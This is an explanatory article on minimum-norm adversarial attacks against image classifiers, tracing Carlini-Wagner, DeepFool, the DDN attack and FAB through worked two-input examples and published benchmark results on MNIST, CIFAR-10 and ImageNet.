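# Fast minimum-norm adversarial attacks, from decoupled direction and norm to primal-dual methods

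## The smallest-perturbation problem and what it cost to solve in 2018

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in a 2014 paper, and researchers have since written many algorithms, known as attacks, that search for such changes. Researchers use attacks mainly to measure how robust a classifier is. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change, or perturbation, that makes the classifier err on a given input, and the size of that perturbation is a measure of the classifier's robustness on that input.

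Nobody can compute the smallest perturbation exactly for a network of practical size, so attacks approximate it, and a better approximation usually takes longer. In 2018, the attack with the best reputation for accuracy was one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published in 2016. It took tens of thousands of gradient computations per image. Newer attacks, most of them from 2018 to 2021, cut that to hundreds. They differ mainly in how they balance keeping the perturbation small with making the classifier wrong.

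### The problem and its vocabulary

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest one is the prediction. Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k and y for the true class. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

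m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it errs. The minimum-norm problem is then to choose a perturbation δ so as to

minimise ‖δ‖_p, subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every entry i.

The second condition is the box constraint, which keeps the perturbed image valid. The smallest perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary, where two logits are equal, but an attack returns a point slightly past it. This version of the problem is untargeted, so any wrong class counts, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand.

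The p in ‖δ‖_p specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation δ. ℓ0 counts the changed entries, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. None of them matches human perception well. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) declined to say which was best and built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because earlier work had used those norms.

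They also assumed that the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. This is called the "white-box" setting, and every attack discussed below requires it. Full access lets the attacker compute gradients. A forward pass evaluates the network once on an input, and a backward pass computes how an output changes with each input entry. These passes take up nearly all of an attack's running time on a large network.

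### An example with two inputs

A toy classifier with two inputs, no box constraint and a straight decision boundary is enough to show most of what the attacks do. Let its margin be

m(δ) = 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂.

With no perturbation, the margin is 1 and the classifier is correct. The gradient of the margin is (−3, −4), so increasing either input lowers the margin, and the second input has more effect per unit of change.

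The distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation δ can change a linear function with gradient g by at most ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Reducing a margin of m to zero therefore requires a perturbation with an ℓp norm of at least m / ‖g‖_q, and some perturbation of exactly that size is enough.

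| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Dual norm of (−3, −4) | Smallest perturbation | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 5 | (0.12, 0.16) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 7 | (1/7, 1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 4 | (0, 0.25) | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The ℓ2 solution follows the gradient, the ℓ∞ solution moves both inputs equally, and the ℓ1 solution changes only the more sensitive one. The ℓ0 count has no dual norm, but its minimum here is 1 because changing either input alone can cross the boundary.

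### Why a fixed budget is easier

Most robustness testing uses a different kind of attack, which takes a perturbation size ε chosen in advance and looks for the worst loss within it. This is a fixed-budget attack. The loss is often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class:

−log( e^{f_y} / Σ_j e^{f_j} )

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For ℓ∞, each iteration moves every entry by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss (the sign of the gradient), then projects the result back onto the permitted set.

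Projection moves to the nearest permitted point, which takes little computation for a norm limit. For ℓ∞, the attack clips each component of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole vector to length ε if it is longer than that. In the toy example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so projection scales it down to (0.06, 0.08). The margin at that point is 0.5, so the attack fails at this budget.

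The minimum-norm problem instead minimises the norm, with misclassification as the constraint. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that no simple projection handles a constraint on the model's prediction. The region where a deep network errs is too complicated to write down in a usable form. Projecting the original image onto that region would mean finding the nearest misclassified point, which is the problem the attack is trying to solve.

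Solving the harder problem gives an answer for every budget. In the toy example, a fixed-budget attack fails at 0.1 and succeeds at 0.3, but neither result shows that the threshold is 0.2. Over a whole test set, researchers usually want to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right when perturbations up to size ε are allowed. With one minimum-norm result per image, they can compute it for any ε by counting the images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε, whereas PGD would need a separate run for each ε. Rony and colleagues did this for an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), using the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image. From that one set of perturbations, they computed a robust accuracy of 40.8% at an ℓ2 size of 1.5 and 9.2% at 2.0.

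Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) state in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that solving the minimum-norm problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, which makes it more general and more difficult. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, preferred minimum-norm attacks for evaluating robustness on the same grounds. Someone who cares about a single threshold has less reason to spend the computation needed to cover every ε.

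### How far from the true minimum

The problem is non-convex, so a gradient-based search can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but worse than some point elsewhere. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that it is also NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. Any adversarial example an attack finds is at least as far from the input as the nearest one, so the attack can only overestimate the smallest distance. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

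Measuring the error directly requires a network small enough to solve exactly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained one on MNIST with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on it, then searched for the true minimum by binary search with Reluplex, a verification program that can prove no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Ten images with 9 target classes each gave 90 problems for each network and norm, and Reluplex timed out on many of them. Where it did finish under ℓ∞, the attack's perturbations were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found.

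The cause was local minima. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it, whereas random moves hardly helped. These results come from one tiny architecture and ten digits, and nobody can repeat the check on the networks that people actually attack. For those networks, "tightness" has to mean closeness to the smallest known perturbation. In *AttackBench*, for instance, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use the best result from all the attacks they tested as the reference for each image.

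### DeepFool: treating the classifier as linear

The toy example was easy because its boundary was straight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats every classifier's boundaries as straight and corrects the resulting error by iterating. At each step, it replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current point, which makes the boundary between the true class y and each rival class k flat. The distance to that flat boundary is |f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖_q, the same dual-norm formula as above. DeepFool moves to the nearest flat boundary and repeats the process until the prediction changes. It also lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to carry the point over the boundary. On the toy classifier, it reaches (0.12, 0.16) in one step. On a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with more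 than 7 seconds for the method of Szegedy and colleagues.

DeepFool's weakness is that each jump starts from where the last one ended, so nothing draws the point back towards the original image. The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the procedure is greedy and may miss the optimum. How much this matters varies widely with the dataset and model. In the 2018 experiments of Rony and colleagues, DeepFool fooled the MNIST classifier on only 75.4% of images, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 1.97 over those successes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time with a mean of 1.40. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, DeepFool had the smaller mean, 0.38 against 0.47, and a 98.5% success rate. Against an adversarially trained MNIST model (one trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool), DeepFool's median was 5.29, about two and a half times the 2.11 of Carlini and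 Wagner's slower attack. Because DeepFool does worst on robust models, it is poorly suited to comparing defences.

### Carlini and Wagner: a penalty in place of the constraint

Carlini and Wagner kept the size of the perturbation in view throughout the search. They dropped the misclassification constraint and added a penalty for violating it, which in the untargeted ℓ2 case gives the objective

‖δ‖₂² + C · max(m(x + δ), 0).

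The penalty weight C sets how much misclassification counts against perturbation size. While the classifier is right, the second term pushes the image towards the boundary. Once the classifier errs, that term is zero and minimising the objective only shrinks the perturbation. To satisfy the box constraint, they wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised over w. They minimised the objective with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and searched for the smallest C that produces an adversarial example, rerunning the whole minimisation for each value. In their tests, this choice of C came within 5% of the result for the best C in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

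The choice of logits over probabilities was important. Near a correctly classified image, the probability of the true class is often so close to 1 that the cross-entropy is almost flat, and it steepens by orders of magnitude toward the boundary. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. No fixed C works for the whole search, because a weight large enough to move it away from the original image is far too large near the boundary.

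In the extreme case, the gradient vanishes. Defensive distillation, a defence of the time, made logits about a hundred times larger as a side effect. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that gradients rounded to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attacks failed, so the defence looked strong. This condition, in which gradients are useless even though adversarial examples exist nearby, is called gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks found adversarial examples for every image on the distilled networks.

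The same method did not work for the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ0 count gives no usable gradient, and the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest entry. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent on the ℓ∞ norm reduces the first and leaves the second free to grow, then does the reverse at the next step, and makes almost no progress. Carlini and Wagner wrote a separate procedure for each norm. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that matters least after each run. The ℓ∞ attack penalises every entry above a limit and keeps lowering the limit.

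### The right price

What C should be is easiest to see in the toy example. While the margin is positive, the objective is

δ₁² + δ₂² + C(1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives δ = (1.5C, 2C), a vector of length 2.5C. The margin there is 1 − 12.5C, which is positive for any C below 0.08. With C = 0.04, the minimum is at (0.06, 0.08), halfway to the boundary, and further iterations won't move it. The run produces no adversarial example, so its gradient computations are wasted. At C = 0.08, the minimum is at (0.12, 0.16), the correct answer.

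That value, 0.08, is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. The general theory forms the Lagrangian ‖δ‖₂² + λ·m(δ) and looks for a point on the boundary where the two terms pull equally hard in opposite directions. Here this means 2δ = λ(3, 4), and only λ = 0.08 puts that point on the boundary. The multiplier is a price, the rate at which the objective rises as the constraint tightens. Ask for a margin of −0.01 instead of 0 and the smallest squared length goes from 0.04 to about 0.0408, an increase of 0.08 × 0.01. (Prices depend on the currency. With plain length in the objective instead of squared length, the multiplier is 0.2.)

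The penalty is zero past the boundary, so the minimum stays at (0.12, 0.16) for any C above 0.08. But if C is too high, gradient descent overshoots it. With C = 8 and a step size of 0.01, the first step has length 0.4, twice the distance to the boundary. From there only the length term acts, and it shrinks the perturbation by 2% per step, so the attack needs 34 more steps to come back to about 0.201. The next step takes it inside the boundary, and the penalty pushes it out again.

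A large C does more harm when the boundary is curved. The search takes what Carlini and Wagner described as over-greedy early steps, moving towards the easiest crossing without regard to distance, and ends in a poor local minimum. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with C below 0.1. With C above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary.

### A separate search for every image

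The linear case suggests that no single value of C works for all images, so a researcher can't save computation by finding it once and reusing it. For a linear margin m with gradient g, the multiplier is 2m / ‖g‖₂², so it varies with how confident the classifier is and how steep the margin is around each image. It also varies with the scale of the logits, which has no effect on robustness. Doubling all the logits halves the multiplier without changing any prediction.

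Experiments on real networks support this. Rony and colleagues recorded the best C that the Carlini–Wagner search found for each MNIST image, and the values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed a higher C than ordinary ones, which fits the formula, since their boundaries lie further away. A weight tuned on one model may therefore be wrong for another, including the robust models that people most want to measure.

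Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore uses binary search to find the optimal multiplier, and each trial value requires a complete optimisation (Matyasko and Chau, 2021, *PDPGD*). Rony and colleagues tested a configuration with 9 trial values and up to 10,000 steps for each. Early stopping kept the count below the maximum of 90,000, but the attack still averaged 54,007 gradient computations per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

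Part of that computation was precautionary. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations for completeness, but reported that Adam came within 95% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Cutting the attack short did not work well, however. When Rony and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with a fixed C, after tuning C and the learning rate for each dataset, its mean ℓ2 perturbation on ImageNet rose from 0.47 to 0.99. Splitting the 100 steps into four trials of 25, so that the attack could adjust C for each image, raised the mean further to 1.58.

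## 2018: separating the direction of a perturbation from its size

Rony and colleagues released Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) in November 2018 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. DDN has no penalty weight to find, so every gradient computation goes into improving the perturbation. It handles the perturbation's direction and ℓ2 length separately. The gradient sets the direction, and DDN shortens the perturbation if the classifier is currently wrong and lengthens it if the classifier is right.

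### One iteration

The attack starts at the original image with a radius ε of 1. Each iteration then goes through five operations:

1. Run the network on the current image x + δ, note whether it errs, and compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy.
2. Scale g to length α, the step size, and add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image was adversarial, or by 1 + γ if it was not, where γ is a small fixed number.
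4. Rescale the new δ so that its ℓ2 length is exactly ε.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and, optionally, round it to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image.

Operations 2 and 4 together amount to

δ ← ε · (δ + αg/‖g‖₂) / ‖δ + αg/‖g‖₂‖₂.

After the last iteration, the attack returns the adversarial image it found that is closest to the original. A targeted attack works the same way, except that it steps in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy of the target class.

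This is close to PGD with a budget that changes at every step. The main difference is that in operation 4, DDN also stretches perturbations that are too short, whereas PGD only shortens those that are too long. Every DDN candidate therefore lies on the sphere of radius ε around the original image before clipping. An iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, because the forward pass needed for the gradient also gives the prediction.

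The toy classifier from the previous section, with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, shows why it helps to treat direction and length separately. Suppose the search has reached (0, 0.26), which is adversarial with a margin of −0.04 but is not in the direction that reaches the decision boundary soonest. Shortening it by 5% without changing its direction would give (0, 0.247), where the margin is +0.012 and the classifier is correct again. DDN first adds a step along the gradient. With α = 0.1 that step is (0.06, 0.08), which leads to (0.06, 0.34), and rescaling to length 0.247 gives about (0.043, 0.243). The margin there is about −0.10, which is lower than at (0, 0.26) even though the perturbation is shorter.

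Rony and colleagues lowered the step length α from 1 to 0.01 along a half cosine wave, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. If the perturbation has length 0.2, a step of length 1 early in the search almost replaces its direction with that of the latest gradient, while a step of 0.01 near the end turns it by at most 3 degrees.

### Why the gradient has unit length

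DDN uses the cross-entropy loss, even though its gradients vary hugely in size, which led Carlini and Wagner to prefer logits. DDN scales the gradient to a fixed length and keeps only its direction, so the first step has length α however confident the classifier is.

If the toy classifier has only two classes, the gradient of its cross-entropy is (3, 4)/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. At the original input, where m = 1, the gradient's length is about 1.34. Multiplying the logits by ten does not move the boundary, but it shrinks the gradient at the same input to about 0.002. Normalising the gradient gives the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), in both cases.

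Normalisation can't give a direction to a gradient that has rounded to zero, as happened with defensive distillation, because a zero vector has no direction. Pintor and colleagues chose the logit difference over the cross-entropy for their later attack because saturation affects the logit difference less.

### Why there is no penalty weight

An attack needs a penalty weight only when it combines misclassification and perturbation size in one objective. DDN keeps them separate and adjusts ε based on whether the classifier errs, regardless of the value of the loss. This also avoids a second problem that Rony and colleagues saw with cross-entropy, which can dominate the size term in a combined objective because it has no upper limit.

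Like C, the radius has to suit each image, but DDN corrects ε after every gradient computation, whereas C is corrected only after a whole minimisation. DDN can also correct a poor starting radius quickly. From a starting value of 1, seven increases of 5% bring ε to 1.41, roughly the mean distance that the slow attack found on MNIST, and 22 decreases of 5% bring it to 0.32, about DDN's median on ImageNet.

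### Choosing γ

A large γ moves the radius quickly but searches coarsely around the boundary. A small γ searches finely but may not get there in time. Rony and colleagues chose the value from the way computers store images. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one pixel by one level, which is a perturbation of length 1/255. If the attack rounds its images, a change to that pixel of just under 1.5 levels still rounds to one level. The radius therefore needs to be able to fall below 1.5/255, or 3/510, within the K iterations of a run:

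ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 3/510, which gives γ > 1 − (3/(510 ε₀))^(1/K).

For a starting radius ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the threshold is 0.0501, which they rounded to 0.05. Strictly, the rounded value is slightly too small, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00592 and the target, 3/510, is about 0.00588. The difference could matter only for an image where changing a single pixel by one level fools the classifier.

The same inequality would allow a γ of about 0.017 for 300 iterations and 0.005 for 1,000, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 regardless of the number of iterations. Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, has the same defaults: a starting radius of 1, 100 steps and a γ of 0.05.

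A 5% change in radius sounds too coarse for finding a minimum, but the search ends up finer than that. At the nearest point of the boundary, the sphere just touches it and the gradient points the same way as δ. Further steps then leave the direction unchanged, and the radius goes up and down across the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply it by

(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

which is 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. Each pair of iterations lowers the radius by a quarter of a percent.

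On the toy classifier, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation has length 0.2. The original input is correctly classified, so the first iteration raises ε to 1.05 and moves to (0.63, 0.84), which is far past the boundary. The next 32 iterations each shrink the radius by 5%, down to 0.2034. The 33rd shrinking step takes it to 0.1932, and the classifier is right again. From there the radius alternates:

| Iteration | Radius ε | Classifier errs? | Best length so far |
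|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | yes | 1.0500 |
| 33 | 0.2034 | yes | 0.2034 |
| 34 | 0.1932 | no | 0.2034 |
| 35 | 0.2029 | yes | 0.2029 |
| 36 | 0.1927 | no | 0.2029 |
| 45 | 0.2004 | yes | 0.2004 |
| 47 | 0.1999 | no | 0.2004 |
| 48 | 0.2099 | yes | 0.2004 |
| 86 | 0.2001 | yes | 0.2001 |

At iteration 47 the radius falls just short of the boundary, so the attack increases it a second time in a row, and the slow descent begins again from 0.2099. After 100 iterations the shortest adversarial perturbation found has length 0.2001, within 0.1% of the true minimum. The attack spent a third of the run reducing the radius from 1. Because the boundary is straight and the first gradient points in the right direction, this example tests only the search for the length. On a real network, the attack has to adjust the direction at the same time.

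### The untargeted experiments

Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They trained the same convolutional networks as Carlini and Wagner for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used a pre-trained Inception v3 for ImageNet. They kept DDN's settings fixed except for the number of steps, and rounded its images to 256 levels at every iteration.

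In the table below, the mean covers only the images on which an attack succeeded, while the median covers all images and counts each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. The times are totals for 1,000 images on one GPU. No time is given for DeepFool because the available implementation ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

| Dataset | Attack | Success (%) | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Time (s) |
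|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 1.3961 | 1.4121 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4 | 1.9685 | 2.2909 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100.0 | 1.4563 | 1.4506 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 300 steps | 100.0 | 1.4357 | 1.4386 | 300 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 1.4240 | 1.4342 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 0.1543 | 0.1453 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
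| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7 | 0.1796 | 0.1497 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100.0 | 0.1503 | 0.1333 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 300 steps | 100.0 | 0.1487 | 0.1322 | 300 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 0.1480 | 0.1317 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 0.4692 | 0.3980 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5 | 0.3800 | 0.2655 | 41 | – |
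| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6 | 0.3831 | 0.3227 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 300 steps | 100.0 | 0.3749 | 0.3210 | 300 | 1,779 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 0.3617 | 0.3188 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

On ImageNet, 100 steps of DDN took under ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took about 215 times as long. DDN's mean perturbation was also 18% smaller. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 reduced the mean perturbation by 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 2.2% on MNIST and 5.6% on ImageNet, so DDN gained little after the first 100 steps.

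The results on tightness are more mixed. On MNIST, DDN's mean was 4.3% larger than Carlini and Wagner's after 100 steps and still 2% larger after 1,000. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median was clearly lower than DDN's, 0.2655 against 0.3227, and remained lower even when DDN ran for 1,000 steps. DDN's mean was lower than DeepFool's only from 300 steps on. DeepFool evidently did better on the typical ImageNet image and much worse on a minority, which raised its mean well above its median. This made it a good choice for a quick estimate on this one network, but its many failures on MNIST make it hard to rely on for an unfamiliar model.

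The ImageNet figures also suggest that the slow attack may have been poorly tuned. A method that computes 21,309 gradients per image shouldn't find larger perturbations than one that computes 41. Rony and colleagues ran the long version with the settings from Carlini and Wagner's paper and tuned only the versions limited to 100 iterations, so better settings might have narrowed the gap in perturbation size between it and DDN. Those settings would have had to cut the running time enormously to bring it close to DDN's.

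DDN did better than those 100-iteration versions on every dataset. With a fixed C, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean perturbation norm of 1.59 on MNIST and 0.173 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.46 and 0.150 for DDN. Rony and colleagues tried 35 combinations of C and learning rate for the older attack and did no such tuning for DDN, which seems to favor the older attack. However, according to the *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* (2019), they picked the combination that did best in targeted attacks, which may not have been the best one for untargeted attacks.

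The same paper also tested a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, a Wide ResNet without adversarial training. There, 1,000 steps of DDN gave a mean perturbation size of 0.1430, 6% worse than Carlini and Wagner's 0.1343. On the adversarially trained MNIST model of Madry and colleagues, DDN's mean was better, at 1.84 against 2.08, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so DDN had missed closer adversarial examples for many images. The model's measured robust accuracy therefore depended on the choice of attack. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, it was 73.0% with Carlini and Wagner's attack alone, 69.9% with DDN alone and 67.3% with all three.

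DDN was also fast enough to run inside a training loop. An MNIST model trained on its examples kept 87.2% accuracy at that perturbation size. The model of Madry and colleagues kept 67.3%, but it had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks rather than ℓ2 ones.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks are harder because the nearest decision boundary usually leads to a class other than the target. Rony and colleagues attacked each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image once for each of the nine wrong classes, and each ImageNet image once for each of 100 randomly chosen classes, for a total of 100,000 ImageNet attacks. They reported both the average over all targets and the result for each image's hardest target.

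| Dataset | Attack | Mean ℓ2, all targets | Mean ℓ2, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full search | 1.948 | 2.537 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 1.976 | 2.601 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.951 | 2.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full search | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 0.293 | 0.417 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full search | 0.96 | 2.22 |
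| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 1.026 | 1.707 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.844 | 1.224 |

On MNIST, DDN matches Carlini and Wagner's slower attack once it has 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack stays ahead by 2% to 4%. On ImageNet, 100 iterations of DDN beat it only for the hardest targets, and DDN needed 300 to get ahead on average, although Rony and colleagues wrote that 100 were enough. This comparison is also weaker than the others because they copied the Carlini–Wagner figures from the 2016 paper instead of rerunning the attack on their own images.

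Carlini and Wagner's attack often missed the hardest targets when it ran for only 100 steps with one penalty weight C for the whole dataset. It succeeded on 31.7% of MNIST images and 66.2% of ImageNet images, while DDN succeeded on 100% and 99.5% with the same number of steps. The fixed-C attack's mean norm on MNIST, 2.606, covers only the images on which it succeeded, so it isn't directly comparable with DDN's 2.601.

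### A contest without gradients

Rony and Hafemann also entered DDN in a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. Attackers could see only a defended model's final decision, not its gradients, and could make at most 1,000 queries per image. The organisers scored each attack by its median ℓ2 perturbation against the five best defences. Rony and Hafemann came first in the untargeted track, which had 96 participants, and third in the targeted one. A model they trained on DDN examples also placed third among the defences.

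DDN needs gradients, so they ran it and a one-step gradient attack on eleven networks of their own, relying on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models. They kept only the direction of each perturbation and searched along it for the defended model's boundary, first increasing the length exponentially and then using binary search. They refined the best result with a different attack, which needs only the model's decisions.

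The first-place finish is therefore evidence that DDN finds directions that transfer well, at least as part of a larger system. It is weak evidence about whether DDN finds the right length, since the entry discarded DDN's lengths and searched for new ones. The team also found that directions from adversarially trained models transferred better. The targeted version often found no adversarial example and instead submitted a training image of the target class.

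### Why DDN works only for ℓ2

Measuring ε in another norm when rescaling is not enough to adapt DDN to that norm, as the toy classifier shows. Each gradient step points along (3, 4), and rescaling multiplies both entries by the same factor, so the perturbation stays on the line through (3, 4) whatever the norm. This line meets the boundary at (0.12, 0.16), which is the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞ or ℓ1. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.16, while the smallest possible is 1/7, or about 0.143. Its ℓ1 size is 0.28, while the smallest possible is 0.25. Both sizes are 12% too large, and more iterations would not reduce them.

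Stepping along the sign of the gradient would fix the ℓ∞ case here, because it changes both entries equally, which is the right direction for that norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms, which favour sparse perturbations, are harder to handle. The best ℓ1 perturbation of the toy input has a first entry of zero, but multiplying a nonzero entry by a positive factor never makes it zero. Rescaling also leaves the ℓ0 norm unchanged, because 0.12 and 0.16 are two changed entries at any scale.

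Pintor and colleagues objected more broadly that forcing every perturbation to have size exactly ε keeps the attack from exploring its surroundings and finding a good direction of descent, especially under sparse norms. Their own attack allows any size up to ε. In their later paper on augmented Lagrangian attacks, Rony and colleagues themselves class DDN among the attacks customised for a particular distance. Such attacks, they say, are fast because they exploit that distance's geometry, so they don't carry over to other distances.

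## 2019: following the decision boundary towards the original image

DDN reaches the decision boundary by lengthening and shortening a perturbation, and it works only for ℓ2. Three attacks from 2019 use gradients to estimate where the boundary lies near the current point, then look for the point on it closest to the original image. One of them, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with the same procedure. Croce and Hein released it in July 2019 and presented it at ICML in 2020. It extends DeepFool, which also treats the boundary as straight but never moves back towards the original image.

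### One iteration of FAB

FAB starts at the original image x. At each iteration, it computes the logits and their gradients at the current point z. As in DeepFool, it uses these to form a flat approximation of the boundary between the true class y and each rival class, then computes each approximation's distance from z with the dual-norm formula. FAB moves towards the class whose approximate boundary is closest.

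The class with the nearest boundary can depend on the norm. Suppose the toy classifier, with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, also has a third class whose logit is 1 − 4.5δ₂ below that of the true class. The boundary with the third class is 1/4.5, or about 0.222, away in every norm. The boundary with the original rival class is nearer under ℓ2, at 0.2, but it is 0.25 away under ℓ1, so FAB would move towards the third class under ℓ1.

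DeepFool would now jump to P(z), the point on the flat boundary nearest to z. FAB also computes P(x), the point on the same flat boundary nearest to the original image, and takes a weighted average of the two moves:

z ← (1 − α)·(z + η(P(z) − z)) + α·(x + η(P(x) − x)).

The weight α pulls the search towards the original image. FAB sets it from the distances of the two points to the flat boundary, d(z) and d(x):

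α = min( d(z) / (d(z) + d(x)), α_max ).

When z is already close to the boundary, α is small and the search stays near z, where the flat approximation is more reliable because it is built from the gradients at z. Croce and Hein capped α at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For those datasets they also set the factor η to 1.05, which lengthens both moves by 5% so that the new point is more likely to land past the boundary. FAB then clips the result to the box.

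When the new point fools the classifier, FAB stores it if it is closer to the original than any earlier adversarial point. FAB then takes a backward step towards the original, keeping a fraction β = 0.9 of the perturbation. The next iteration therefore starts close to the boundary and can cross it again at a point nearer the original.

On the toy classifier under ℓ2, the first iteration starts at the original input, so both projections are (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. The factor η increases the length to 0.21, where the margin is −0.05. The backward step reduces it to 0.189, where the classifier is correct again. The boundary is now 0.011 away, so α is 0.011/0.211, or about 0.05, and the second iteration gives a length of about 0.201. DDN took more than 40 iterations to get that close, mainly because it had to reduce its radius from 1.

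This example makes FAB look good because the flat approximation is exact and the first direction is already correct. The pull towards the original image matters when the direction is wrong. Suppose the search has reached (0, 0.25), which is on the boundary but 0.15 away from the nearest boundary point to the original image. The backward step gives (0, 0.225), which is 0.02 from the boundary, so α is 0.02/0.22, or 1/11. Without the stretch by η, P(z) is (0.012, 0.241) and P(x) is (0.12, 0.16). Their weighted average is about (0.022, 0.234), which has length 0.235.

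The sideways error has fallen by 18%, from 0.15 to 0.123. The backward step removes 10% of the error, and the weighted average removes 9% of what is left. Each further iteration reduces the error by the same percentage, so after ten iterations the perturbation has length 0.201, compared with 0.207 for the backward step alone.

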